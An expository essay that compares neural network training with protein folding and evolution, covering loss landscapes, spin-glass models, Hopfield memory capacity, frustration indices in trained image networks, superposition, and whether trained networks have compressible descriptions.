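A protein changes on two timescales. A single chain folds while its sequence stays the same, and evolution changes the sequence over many generations. Training a neural network resembles both processes, and the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

If training is like folding, the weights correspond to the chain's conformation and the loss to its energy. If training is like evolution, the weights correspond to the sequence, and folding corresponds to the trained network processing a single input, such as a picture. The network passes the input through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and combines the results into a single number, called its activation.

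| Protein | Training as folding | Training as evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Training data and the network's layout | Weights |
| Conformation | Weights | Activations |
| Energy | Loss | Usually nothing |
| Folding | Training | Computing the answer to one input |
| Native state | Trained weights | Activations that give the answer |
| Evolution | Researchers' choice of data and layout | Training |
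| Heat | Randomness in the training steps | Randomness during the computation, if any |

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, compare training with a suddenly cooled glass instead of a protein. They also treat the weights as the moving parts and the loss as the energy. In the comparison with folding, the training data correspond to the protein's sequence because they determine the loss for every setting of the weights.

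The evolution comparison is clearest in John Hopfield's model of memory, which Sherrington describes. The strengths of the connections between units define an energy landscape, and the units' activations move downhill into one of its many valleys, each of which stores a memory. Changing the connections reshapes the landscape, as a mutation reshapes a protein's. But the model requires every connection to have the same strength in both directions. Most networks in use today pass signals one way through their layers, and their computation does not descend an energy landscape.

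### Why a smooth loss surface is not enough

Suppose a network is a table with one weight for each training example, and its answer to example i is the weight wᵢ. The correct answers yᵢ are a million coin tosses, written as +1 or −1, and the loss is the sum of (wᵢ − yᵢ)². This loss surface is a bowl that curves equally in every direction. Gradient descent therefore shrinks every error by the same factor, so one number, the fraction of the starting error that remains, describes the whole course of training.

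The trained table still takes about a million bits to describe, because coin tosses have no shorter description. A funnel in the loss therefore doesn't imply a simple computation, since it only describes how the weights reached their final values.

The evolution comparison could still fail, but only it could support the claim that the finished computation has a short description, because only it is about that computation.

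### Loss surfaces as spin glasses

Most of the physics literature also treats the loss as an energy, but compares networks with glasses instead of proteins. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, wanted to explain why large networks train to similar losses from different random starts. In a network with three layers of weights, an input reaches the output along many paths, and each path multiplies it by three weights. After several simplifications, the loss becomes, up to constants,

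L = (1/Λ) × (sum of Xᵢⱼₖ wᵢwⱼwₖ over all i, j and k),

where Λ is the number of distinct weights, the squares of the weights add up to Λ, and the X are independent random numbers. This is the energy of a well-studied spin glass.

In a large system of this kind, almost all the local minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest loss. Reaching the lowest one would take exponentially long, as it would for a random protein chain, but a network doesn't need to reach it. Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with 25 to 500 hidden units (units between input and output) on small images of handwritten digits. As the networks grew, the final losses varied less, and the correlation between the loss on the training images and the loss on new ones fell from 0.76 to 0.41. Further reductions in training loss would therefore have mattered less in large networks.

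A protein needs one particular structure to work, so reaching any one of many low minima isn't enough. A network has many equivalent solutions from symmetry alone. Reordering the units of a 100-unit hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the output, and there are about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.

The simplifications are severe. Choromanska and colleagues treated the inputs to different paths as independent, although every path from the same pixel carries the same input. They also assumed that each path is equally likely to be active, and called their assumptions "possibly unrealistic". In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020), Baskerville, Keating and colleagues relaxed the restriction on how units combine their inputs, but still described the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces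 of neural networks* (2023), researchers have since stopped deriving explicit links of this kind and use spin-glass models as test cases for training methods.

### Do large networks get trapped?

Baity-Jesi and colleagues looked for glassy behaviour in the training of real networks. They tracked the loss and the average squared distance the weights moved in networks with about 60,000 to 300 million weights. A cooling glass ages, meaning it changes more slowly the longer it has been cooling. The networks also aged as their loss fell. But their loss approached zero, while the spin glass used for comparison stays stuck well above its lowest energy. The networks' weights then drifted along the bottom of the loss surface.

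Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowing to a growing number of flat directions, along which the loss hardly changes. One of their networks had 10,000 hidden units and, according to earlier theory, probably no barriers, yet its training slowed too. When they cut it to 10 hidden units, its loss levelled off above zero and its weights showed glass-like dynamics.

Later results add detail but do not revive the view that large networks behave like glasses. Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about 10,000 small networks, many of them to tell odd digits from even ones. They added random kicks to the weights, and the strength of the kicks acted as a temperature. They saw ageing at low temperatures, but not the caging typical of glasses, in which neighbours temporarily hold a particle in place. Nor did relaxation times become infinite above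 zero temperature. Once there were about 0.18 weights per training image, the loss could reach nearly zero, but whether it did depended on the starting weights.

They also varied a penalty on large weights. A strong penalty turned the loss surface into a single bowl with every weight at zero at the bottom, so the simplest surface in the study produced a useless network.

Small networks can have bad minima. *Sharp description of local minima* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) analyses a "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" network. When both had the same number of hidden units, training often stopped at one of a few distinct losses. At these minima, some of the student's units pointed the wrong way and the others had adjusted to compensate, so no small change to the weights lowered the loss. With 17 units in the teacher and 19 in the student, most of these minima disappeared.

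Spare units help a network avoid traps during training, much as an unusual sequence helps a protein avoid them during folding. Evolution removed the traps from a protein's landscape by selecting among sequences of about the same length, whereas adding units to a network opens paths around them. Large networks can therefore train well without anything like minimal frustration.

### A low-dimensional route through training

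Hodas and Stinis (2018), in *Doing the Impossible*, drew the comparison with folding explicitly. They argued that funnel-like regions of the loss surface guide the weights onto a low-dimensional surface, so training doesn't have to search the whole space. They attributed this to correlations between layers, which they measured by mutual information:

MI(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known.

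Hodas and Stinis trained networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. Some of the networks had a shortcut that added the first layer's output to the last layer's. During training, they measured the mutual information between the activations of these two layers. It rose in plain networks, but started high and then fell in networks with the shortcut, whose error also dropped much faster. Hodas and Stinis concluded that high mutual information shrinks the space of possible weights by a factor of about 2^(n × MI), where n is the number of layers and MI is the mutual information.

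The experiments don't establish this, because they measured activations, and high mutual information between activations doesn't necessarily restrict the weights. For example, if a layer has 100 units that each add up 100 inputs with random weights, the inputs can almost always be recovered exactly from the outputs. The layer loses no information, even though all 10,000 of its weights are random. The shortcut also sends corrections directly to the first layer during training, which could explain the faster learning without any funnel.

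Hodas and Stinis acknowledge that accurate networks don't need high mutual information, and in one type of network it rose and then fell during training. They did not measure the shape of the loss surface. They suggest that connections between distant parts of a protein act like shortcuts in a network, reducing the protein's possible arrangements. But proteins whose contacts join distant residues tend to fold more slowly, so the comparison does not hold for folding speed.

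### Local entropy

Work on wide minima supplied a more precise link. Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and co-workers had argued that training finds rare regions where many good solutions lie close together. A solution's local entropy measures how many such neighbours it has. Negri, Tiana and Zecchina (2021), in *The native state of natural proteins optimises local entropy*, applied the idea to proteins. For a conformation Γ,

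S_loc(Γ) = log of the sum over Γ′ of exp[−βU(Γ′) − γd(Γ, Γ′)],

where U is the energy, d is the distance between two conformations, β is the inverse temperature and γ sets the size of the neighbourhood. If one conformation has 1,000 equally good neighbours and another has 10, their local entropies are about 6.9 and 2.3.

Negri and colleagues first chose compact lattice shapes with high local entropy and made each the native state of a Gō model. These shapes were more stable than ordinary compact ones. They also folded faster when the high-entropy neighbourhood extended to the transition state, because the extra entropy lowered the folding barrier.

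They then compared seven natural proteins and one designed protein with artificial compact structures of the same chains. All eight had a higher local entropy than the average artificial structure, five of them by more than one standard deviation. The difference was small for chymotrypsin inhibitor 2 and one other protein. All the energies came from Gō models, so the comparison is about the proteins' shapes and cannot test whether their sequences are minimally frustrated.

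This work fits neither comparison exactly. Its formula replaces the weights of learning theory with conformations, as in the folding comparison. But Negri and colleagues attribute the high local entropy to evolution, which explored many native structures. In a network at a wide minimum, small changes to the weights do little harm, which is closer to a protein's tolerance of mutations than to a funnel that guides folding.

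### Learning an energy function

The two fields share actual mathematics in structure prediction. Schafer, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Learning To Fold Proteins Using Energy Landscape Theory*, explain how to learn an energy function from proteins with known structures. They write the energy as

E = sum of γᵢφᵢ,

where each φᵢ measures one kind of interaction in a conformation and γᵢ is its adjustable strength. A good energy function makes the native state much lower in energy than misfolded structures, or decoys, compared with the spread of the decoys' energies. This means maximising δE/ΔE, which is equivalent to maximising Tf/Tg.

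Let Aᵢ be the average of φᵢ over the decoys minus its native value, and let B be the table of variances and covariances of the φᵢ among the decoys. Then

δE/ΔE = A·γ / √(γ·Bγ).

Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives γ = B⁻¹A, up to an overall scale. Statisticians use a formula of the same form, Fisher's linear discriminant, to separate two groups of measurements.

Suppose there are two kinds of contact, and the native state has four more of each than the average decoy. Their numbers vary independently among the decoys, with a variance of 1 for the first kind and 4 for the second. The formula makes the first kind four times as strong as the second, because it distinguishes the native state more reliably. The ratio δE/ΔE is then 4.5, compared with 3.6 if both kinds are equally strong.

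The right decoys depend on the energy function, so researchers have to repeat the calculation. They start with simple decoys, such as the native structure with its sequence shuffled, and calculate γ. They then run simulations with this γ to find new misfolded structures, use those as decoys to recalculate γ, and repeat until γ stops changing. They fit γ to many proteins at once and test it on others.

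This procedure is a real case of training as evolution. The learned strengths correspond to the network's weights, and the folding simulation corresponds to its computation. Schafer and colleagues point out that designing a sequence for a fixed energy function is the same problem in reverse. But the procedure rewards a funnel directly, whereas ordinary training rewards correct answers. The shared formula therefore shows how to train for a funnel but gives no reason to expect one from ordinary training.

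The funneled landscapes did not come with especially simple parameters either. Two underlying patterns are enough to accurately reproduce an older table of contact energies between the twenty amino acids, but Schafer and colleagues found that their learned tables need about ten. Specifying two patterns takes 39 numbers and specifying ten takes 155, compared with 210 for the full table.

### The argument from selection

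The evolution comparison leads to an argument with four premises:

1. Selection acts on performance, whether or not the solution is simple.
2. Noise penalises fragile solutions.
3. Solutions that withstand noise are globally organised, with few conflicts among their parts.
4. Globally organised solutions have short descriptions.

If all four premises hold for training, trained networks should have compressible computations, meaning that what they compute could be described to a stated accuracy in far fewer bits than their weights take. The premise about performance is fairly safe, although training often also penalizes large weights. The other three premises are doubtful.

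Noise enters proteins and networks at different points. Heat disturbs a protein while it works, and in Maruyama and Kikuchi's lattice model this disturbance turned selection for an active site into selection for a funnel. In ordinary training, the main noise comes from using a random batch of examples at each step. This noise disturbs the weights, so it is more like mutation than heat. It may also fade, because with a squared-error loss, a network that fits every example exactly receives no further corrections, whichever examples a batch contains. Some training methods switch off units at random, which disturbs the computation itself and is a closer counterpart to heat.

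Even with the right noise, a network may be able to resist it locally. The lattice chain depended on its whole structure because no single contact could supply enough energy. A weight has no such fixed limit, so one strong connection can overpower the noise. A penalty on squared weights favours spreading the signal over many connections. Delivering a signal of strength 8 through one weight adds 64 to the penalty, but delivering it through 16 weights of 0.5 each adds only 4, if 16 units carry the same signal. However, the signal can be spread this way without removing conflicts elsewhere in the network. Measurements of frustration in networks are more direct evidence of whether those conflicts are removed.

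The weakest step is the inference that an organised solution has a short description. A network could store the table of a million coin tosses three times and answer by majority vote. If each copy of an answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the vote would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. This solution is robust and free of conflict, but it still takes a million bits to describe.

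Wide minima save some bits. If every weight can vary over an eighth of its range without changing the answers, three bits per weight are enough. A network with a billion weights would still need three billion bits, compared with 16 billion at 16 bits per weight. Further compression would require regularities among the weights, which robustness alone doesn't guarantee. In the lattice models of Negri and colleagues, raising the local entropy even made folding slightly less like a switch between two states. Tests on trained networks are needed to show whether this last premise holds often enough to be useful.

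### What would play the part of Q?

A counterpart to the fraction of native contacts, Q, would measure the progress of training. In Huang and colleagues' student and teacher networks, a good candidate is the set of overlaps between the weights of the student's and teacher's units, together with the overlaps among the student's own units. With 17 units in each network, there are 442 overlaps, however many inputs the networks have. These overlaps determine the loss and how it changes during training. Just as calculating Q requires the native structure, calculating the overlaps requires the teacher's weights, and ordinary training has no known teacher.

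In the evolution comparison, the counterpart has to measure the progress of a computation on one input. Hopfield's model provides it when there is a single stored memory. Let each of N units have the value sᵢ = +1 or −1, let pᵢ be its value in the memory, and set the connection between units i and j to pᵢpⱼ/N. The energy is then

E = −½Nm² + ½, with m = (sum of pᵢsᵢ)/N.

When a network stores one memory, a state's energy depends only on m, its overlap with that memory. The landscape slopes smoothly towards the memory or its mirror image, which has every sign reversed. In a network of 100 units, the memory's 100 bits determine all 4,950 connections. Storing many memories roughens the landscape because they interfere with one another.

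A layered network is harder to describe with a single coordinate like Q. A protein has one native state, whereas even a digit classifier has ten possible answers and would need a measure of progress towards each. Q also works because most of the detail it omits averages out before Q changes much. A layered network applies each layer only once, which leaves no time for such averaging, so a detail that the coordinate omits can still change the answer.

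Researchers could test a proposed coordinate much as they tested Q against the folding probability. They would collect inputs that give the same value of the coordinate at a middle layer, then compare the outputs that the remaining layers produce. If the outputs differ widely, the coordinate leaves out something the computation depends on.

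## Frustration measured in neural networks

Selection removes most of the conflicts among a protein's interactions. To find out whether training does the same for a neural network, we must first define a conflict between weights. Hopfield's memory model is a good starting point because its energy has the same form as a magnet's.

### Conflicts between memories

A single stored pattern p gives units i and j a connection of pᵢpⱼ/N, where N is the number of units. A connection is satisfied when its sign matches the product sᵢsⱼ of the units' current values. If the pattern is random, about half the connections are negative, so the network looks as disordered as a spin glass, but it has no frustration. We can see this by swapping the meaning of up and down for every unit whose value in the pattern is −1 and reversing the signs of all its connections. Every connection is then positive, and the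 network is an ordinary magnet in which all the units can agree.

To store several patterns, the model adds up their contributions to each connection. Each pattern adds 1/N if the two units match in that pattern and subtracts 1/N if they differ, so the majority determines the connection's sign. With two patterns, the contributions either agree or cancel, and both patterns satisfy every remaining connection. With three random patterns, each pattern is in the minority for about a quarter of the pairs, and recalling it leaves those connections unsatisfied. These connections are weaker than average, so they make up only a sixth of the total connection strength.

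The table extends this calculation to more random patterns in a network of 1,000 units.

| Stored patterns | Share of connection strength unsatisfied during recall |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 138 | 45% |

Recall works despite these conflicts. When the network is in a stored memory, each unit receives a signal of strength 1 towards its correct value, plus interference from the other patterns. With M patterns stored in N units, the interference has a standard deviation of about √(M/N). For 50 patterns in 1,000 units this is 0.22, and the interference overturns the signal in about four units per million. For 138 patterns it is 0.37, and the signal is overturned in about four units per thousand. These errors disturb other units, and above a certain value of M/N they multiply until the memory is lost.

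Hopfield estimated in 1982 that this happens at about 0.14 patterns per unit, as *Neural networks* (2023) recounts. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated a limit of 0.138 for random patterns, according to *Spectral Inference Methods on Sparse Graphs* (2016). They used the replica method, a technique from spin-glass theory that is not mathematically rigorous. Feng, Shcherbina and Tirozzi prove in *On the Critical Capacity of the Hopfield Model* that stable recall states exist up to 0.113.

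*High-Capacity Quantum Associative Memories* (2015) reports that above 0.051 patterns per unit, the lowest-energy states are disordered and resemble none of the stored memories. The memories remain local minima and can still be recalled until 0.138 patterns per unit, where recall disappears abruptly.

A protein's sequence usually has to encode only one native state, so evolution can remove most of the conflicts that oppose it. In a network that stores many unrelated patterns, the conflicts come from the patterns themselves, so the network can be highly frustrated and still work well. With 50 patterns, the network in the table recalls almost perfectly even though 41% of its connection strength is unsatisfied. Allosteric proteins, which switch between related structures, are an intermediate case. Parra and colleagues liken them to a slightly overloaded network whose states combine several memories.

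### An index for layered networks

The signs of a layered network's weights can conflict even though the network, unlike Hopfield's model, has no energy to minimise. In *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025) treat such a network as a signed graph. Each unit, including the inputs and outputs, is a node, and each weight is a link with a sign and a strength.

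*Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of signed graphs in social psychology back to Fritz Heider's work in 1946. In these graphs, positive links stand for friendship and negative links for hostility. A graph is balanced if its nodes can be split into at most two groups, with only friendly links inside each group and only hostile links between them. Going through the nodes of one group and reversing the signs of all links at each node then makes every link in the graph positive, just as in the Hopfield network with one memory. Equivalently, a graph is balanced if every closed loop has an even number of negative links.

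To measure how far a graph is from balance, Wendin and colleagues give each node a label sᵢ of +1 or −1 and calculate

e(s) = [sum of (|wᵢⱼ| − sᵢwᵢⱼsⱼ)] / [2 × sum of |wᵢⱼ|],

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between nodes i and j and the sums run over all links. A satisfied link adds nothing to the numerator, and an unsatisfied one adds twice its strength. So e(s) is the share of the total strength that the labels leave unsatisfied. The frustration index is the lowest value that any choice of labels can give. It is 0 for a balanced graph and about 0.5 for a densely connected one with random weights. The labels are separate from the activations, and the network does not move towards the best labels as it computes.

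A plain layered network has no triangles, because its links join only neighbouring layers. Its shortest loops have four nodes, for example an input x, two hidden units a and b, and an output y. Let a equal x when x is positive and b equal x − 1 when that is positive, with both zero otherwise. The output is

y = a − 2b.

As x rises from 0 to 2, y rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then falls back to 0. The four links have weights of 1, 1, 1 and −2, so the loop contains one negative link and can't be balanced. Labelling every node +1 leaves the link of −2 unsatisfied, which gives e = 2/5 = 0.4. Changing the output's label to −1 leaves only the link from a unsatisfied, which gives e = 0.2. This is the frustration index, since at least one link must be unsatisfied and none is weaker than 1.

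The conflict in this example is useful because it lets y rise and then fall. Wendin and colleagues prove that a balanced network is monotone if its units' outputs never fall when their inputs rise. Moving the inputs in the directions of their labels then never moves an output against its label, so no balanced network of this kind could make y rise and then fall. A monotone network need not be balanced, because changing the weight of −2 to −0.5 gives an output that never falls, although the loop is still frustrated and the index is 0.14.

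*Learning structural balance of graphs from quantum spectral features* (2026) explains that checking whether a graph is balanced is quick, but finding the index of an unbalanced graph is hard. Wendin and colleagues use an approximate search that repeatedly flips the label of the node whose links are most unsatisfied overall, until no single flip helps. The search can stop at a local minimum, so it may overestimate the index.

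### Seven image networks

Wendin and colleagues applied this method to seven networks that others had trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The networks have between 1.2 and 61 million adjustable parameters. All are convolutional, which means they apply the same small sets of weights, called filters, at many positions in an image. Counting each use of a weight as a separate link gives graphs with up to 2.8 billion links.

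They compared each trained network with three kinds of randomised network, making 80 versions of each kind.

| Weights | What the comparison preserves | Frustration index |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Everything | About 0.4 |
| Shuffled within each layer | Each layer's set of weights and the repeated filters | Slightly higher than trained |
| Shuffled across layers | The overall set of weights, but not the repeated filters | Higher again |
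| Newly drawn at random | The layout and the repeated filters | About 0.5 |

The trained version had the lowest index in all seven cases. Shuffling weights within layers is most like shuffling a protein's residues, because it keeps the composition and changes only the arrangement. The gap between the trained networks and these shuffled versions is therefore the best evidence that training arranges weights to reduce conflict. The gap is small, but the probability of it arising by chance is below 10⁻⁵⁰.

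That probability comes from repeated searches and shuffles of the same seven networks. It rules out random variation in the search as the cause of the gap, but it doesn't measure how much the index would vary if someone trained the same network again. The seven include two versions each of AlexNet and GoogLeNet, so they cover only five designs.

Part of the drop below 0.5 survives shuffling, so it must come from which weights a layer contains, not how they are arranged. An uneven mix of signs could have this effect. If negative weights made up 58% of the strength in every layer, labeling alternate layers +1 and −1 would leave only 42% unsatisfied, however the weights were arranged. Wendin and colleagues suggest that convolution also helps, but they can't yet explain why, because the newly drawn networks are also convolutional and still have an index near 0.5.

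Vaccario and colleagues warn that conclusions about balance depend on the measure and on the randomised networks used for comparison. In this case, training seems to have removed a fair amount of conflict when the trained weights are compared with newly drawn ones, but much less when they are compared with weights shuffled within layers.

For a given network, searches from 80 different starting labels ended at similar values of the index. Wendin and colleagues infer that the landscape of possible labels is not very rugged near its lowest points. But even a spin glass would give similar values, so this similarity is weak evidence of a smooth landscape. Comparing the final labels would be a better test.

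Across about 500 images, the part of each network that was active for a particular image was nearly always less frustrated than the whole network. Some of this difference may be automatic, because removing inactive units also removes loops in which links could conflict.

Wendin and colleagues describe an index of 0.4 as "rather far from structural balance". The Hopfield network with 50 memories has about the same index, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the index depends on how densely a network is connected.

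### Near-monotone behaviour

If a network is slightly closer to balance than expected by chance, its outputs should also respond more predictably. The best labels found by the search can be used to test this. They assign a direction to each input value (up or down in brightness for one colour at one pixel) and to each of the 1,000 output scores.

Wendin and colleagues changed images by random amounts in the labelled directions and recorded Ω, the share of scores that moved in their own labelled directions. Ω would be 1 in a balanced network. In a frustrated network, some paths from input to output counteract others, so most scores may move in their labelled directions for one image and against them for another. The test therefore measures how far Ω is from 0.5 in either direction. The result is a number λ, chosen so that Ω differs from 0.5 by at least λ in a fraction 2λ of the trials. For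 example, a λ of 0.2 means that in 40% of trials, at least 70% of the scores moved in their labelled directions or at least 70% moved against them. The maximum λ is 0.5.

With 1,000 images and 100 changes to each, λ was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the seven trained networks. λ almost never exceeded 0.05 for untrained networks, or for trained networks with random directions. For a given image, changes of different sizes also tended to push most scores the same way relative to their labels.

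The labelled direction may simply brighten or tint the whole image, because convolution applies the same filters everywhere and so may give many pixels of one colour the same label. A random direction brightens some pixels and darkens others, so its effects largely cancel. Testing plain changes of brightness and colour would show how much of the near-monotone behaviour they explain.

Wendin and colleagues propose that near-monotonicity is a form of implicit regularisation, a kind of simplicity that training produces without explicit instruction. They leave open whether frustration can measure a network's complexity.

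None of the seven networks is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the method would not carry over directly to one. A transformer's attention mechanism recalculates how strongly one part of the input affects another for every input, so a graph of fixed weights doesn't determine the sign of every effect.

### More features than dimensions

Another kind of conflict arises when a layer has to represent many things at once. Researchers who study the inside of networks often describe a layer's activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input that each correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A layer with d units has room for only d perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer represents more than d features by using directions that overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) defines superposition as encoding beyond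 the limit at which features can remain free of interference.

Suppose a layer has two units and every feature has a weight of +1 or −1 on each. Feature A has weights (+1, +1) and feature B has (+1, −1). Their overlap is 1 − 1 = 0, so they don't interfere. A third feature must have the same weights as A or B, possibly with both signs reversed, so it overlaps completely with one of them. Any two of the three pairs can be free of overlap, but all three can't, which is the same kind of frustration as in the triangle of antiferromagnetic spins.

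Overlap causes little interference if few features are present at a time. With 3,072 features in 1,024 dimensions, the squared overlaps between a typical feature and all the others add up to at least 2, compared with 1 for its overlap with itself. If every feature were present at full strength, the interference would exceed the signal. If only two others are present and the overlaps are evenly spread, the typical interference is less than 4% of the signal.

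*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves how large the benefit of superposition can be for a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The proof assumes that features occur independently and that the network raises its outputs to an odd power. With a cubic output and very rare features, a layer of d dimensions can capture on the order of d³ features instead of d, or roughly 1,000 instead of 10 when d is 10, apart from constant factors. A purely linear network gains nothing from superposition.

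Preliminary experiments, so far written up only informally, show how this conflict can affect weights. A small network receives a list of numbers that are all 0 except for two or three 1s, with a little noise added, and has to return the clean list. It trains on effectively unlimited data, so irregularities in its weights cannot come from chance patterns in a limited training set.

When the hidden layer had more units than the list had numbers, each hidden unit could handle a single feature. The weights settled on about five values, with only tiny numerical errors. In a network with 3,072 inputs and 1,024 hidden units, superposition was unavoidable, and the weights into the hidden layer clustered around −1.5, 0 and 1.5, with a random-looking spread around each value.

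The proposed explanation has two stages. Early in training, the weights form a coarse pattern of positive, negative and near-zero values. No such pattern can keep all the features apart, and very many irregular patterns do about equally well, so the network ends up with one of them. Some pairs of features overlap more than others in this pattern, and each weight then shifts slightly to compensate for the overlaps that affect it.

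A simplified theory predicts that these shifts follow a bell curve. The cluster around zero was roughly bell-shaped, but the other two had structure that the theory doesn't explain. The network used an unusual activation function and a modified loss, which make the theory easier to apply. With more common choices, the weights formed a messier pattern. The experiments show that superposition can make weights irregular in a small network, but they are weak evidence about large ones.

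### Why the two results are compatible

The image networks have less frustration than shuffled networks, whereas the denoising network has frustration that training cannot remove. These results are compatible because they concern different conflicts. The frustration index used for the image networks measures whether different paths between the same units have effects of the same sign. In the denoising network, superposition creates conflict between features that share the same units.

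A network can have interference between features without conflicting paths, and vice versa. If three features share two hidden units through positive weights only, every path has a positive effect and the index is 0, but the features still interfere. The four-node network described earlier handles a single input and has no superposition, but its two paths conflict.

The denoising network may combine heavy superposition with a low frustration index. According to the theory behind the experiments, all the large weights into a hidden unit have the same sign. If the unit's large output weights share that sign, relabelling the units whose large weights are negative would satisfy every large weight. The many small weights could still raise the index, so it would have to be measured directly.

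### Why low frustration saves few bits

In a balanced network, one label per node determines the sign of every weight. AlexNet, one of the seven image networks, has about 61 million parameters and 0.94 million nodes. If it were perfectly balanced, describing its signs would take less than a million bits instead of 61 million. But balance doesn't restrict the strengths of the weights, and at 16 bits per weight the whole network takes 976 million bits. Even perfect balance would therefore save only about 6%.

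At an index of 0.4, the saving almost vanishes. If the labels predict 60% of the signs correctly, each sign still takes 0.97 bits on average. For 61 million weights this saves about 1.8 million bits, and listing the labels uses up half of that. The net saving is less than 0.1% of the network's description. (This treats all weights as equally strong and ignores the repeated filters, so it is only a rough estimate.)

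An index of 0 does not guarantee that a network has a short description. As a graph, the table of a million coin tosses described earlier has a million inputs, each joined to one output by a single weight. It has no loops and therefore no frustration, but it takes a million bits to describe. Conversely, a magnet of 1,000 spins in which every pair is equally antiferromagnetic has an index of almost 0.5, but it can be described completely in one clause.

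The denoising network's weights are irregular, and it is also unclear how short a description of the network could be. An exact copy requires the whole pattern. But if almost any random pattern works about as well, a short recipe could produce a network with about the same average error by drawing a new pattern at random and then adjusting the weights, although the new network would confuse different pairs of features.

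Whether such detail can be left out depends on what the description is for. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes adapting renormalisation to establish when small variations inside a network can safely be ignored. Renormalisation is a set of methods from physics for replacing fine detail with its overall effect on larger scales. The paper is a research agenda and does not claim that networks meet the strict conditions under which physicists use these methods.

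## Whether training yields compressible computation

The last premise of the argument from selection is that a well-organised network has a short description. Measuring frustration doesn't test this premise, because it shows how much the network's weights conflict but not how long a description of the network has to be. Four things about a trained network could have a short description, and each has a rough counterpart in proteins.

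| What is described | What someone could do with the description | Counterpart in a protein |
|---|---|---|
| The path of training | Follow a network's predictions as it learns | The evolutionary history of a sequence |
| The input-output function | Predict the network's answers | The structure each sequence folds into |
| The weights | Rebuild the network | The sequence |
| The mechanism | Follow how an input leads to an answer | How the chain folds, which Q summarises |

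Only a short description of the mechanism would correspond to describing folding by the fraction of native contacts, Q. Much of the evidence is about the other three because they are easier to measure.

### The path of training

For *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023), Mao, Griniasty and colleagues trained networks in 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The configurations differed in architecture, size, training method and starting weights. They saved each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 snapshots.

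They represented a snapshot by the probabilities it gave to the ten classes for each of 50,000 training images, which amounts to 450,000 independent numbers. The distance between snapshots u and v is the average over images of

−log [sum over classes c of √(pᵤ(c) pᵥ(c))],

which is zero when the two give identical probabilities. Mao and colleagues then looked for a map with few dimensions that preserved these distances. By their measure, three dimensions captured 76% of the structure and fifty captured 98%. For images the networks had not trained on, the figures were 63% and 95%.

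Mao and colleagues also summarized learning with a single number. They drew the shortest path from "ignorance", where every class is equally probable, to "truth", where the correct class is certain, and defined a network's progress as the position of the nearest point on that path. Progress accounted for 95% of the variation in training error and 88% of the variation in error on new images. It is a reasonable counterpart to Q during training, and like Q, it requires knowing the end point in advance.

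Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of similar layout, only faster. Networks first trained on random labels soon joined that path too. But networks that followed similar paths still differed in accuracy. The simplest design, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, had a median error of 1.5% on the training images and 39.7% on new ones. For a large network of a design better suited to images, the figures were 0.0% and 9.6%.

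*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the small number of dimensions to the task, and supports this with linear models, which can be solved exactly. In a linear model, the error along each independent direction in the data shrinks as e^(−λt), where λ is the variance of the data in that direction. Suppose three directions have a variance of 1 and a thousand others have a variance of 0.001. At time 5, the error has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value along each of the three, but is still at 99.5% along each of the others. Training has moved the model almost entirely in three dimensions, although it has 1,003 weights to adjust.

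Mao and colleagues report that the shortest path from ignorance to truth also lies largely within the same few dimensions, which fits this explanation. Ordinary training does not follow that path, so the training method is probably not the direct cause. If the task is the cause, a simple path is evidence about the photographs but gives little evidence of how the trained network works. The table of coin tosses, for example, had a simple path but incompressible contents.

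### The input-output function

A network's function is the complete list of its outputs, one for each possible input, however the network computes them. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied functions small enough to list in full. Their networks took seven binary digits as input and returned 0 or 1. Seven digits can form 128 different inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions.

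Researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They estimated the complexity of each function by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list of 128 answers. The maximum probability of a function fell exponentially as its complexity rose, as it does for biological forms produced by random mutations.

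Such a bias must be strong to matter, because the number of functions with complexity K grows as about 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), every level of complexity is about equally likely. If it falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions at one level of complexity are together about 1,000 times more likely than those 20 bits simpler, and a network that fits its training data will usually do so in a needlessly complicated way.

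Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias toward simple functions by widening the spread of the random starting weights. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with the stronger bias made far fewer errors when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the larger number of complex functions.

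On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, a wider spread of starting weights again led to more errors on new images. These functions are too large for the full probability calculation, so the only evidence that the same explanation applies is that the results are similar. Mingard and colleagues aimed to explain why large networks generalise at all, not why some do so better than others. They leave open how networks learn useful features, and expect that much of the recent progress in large language models comes from biases that training adds.

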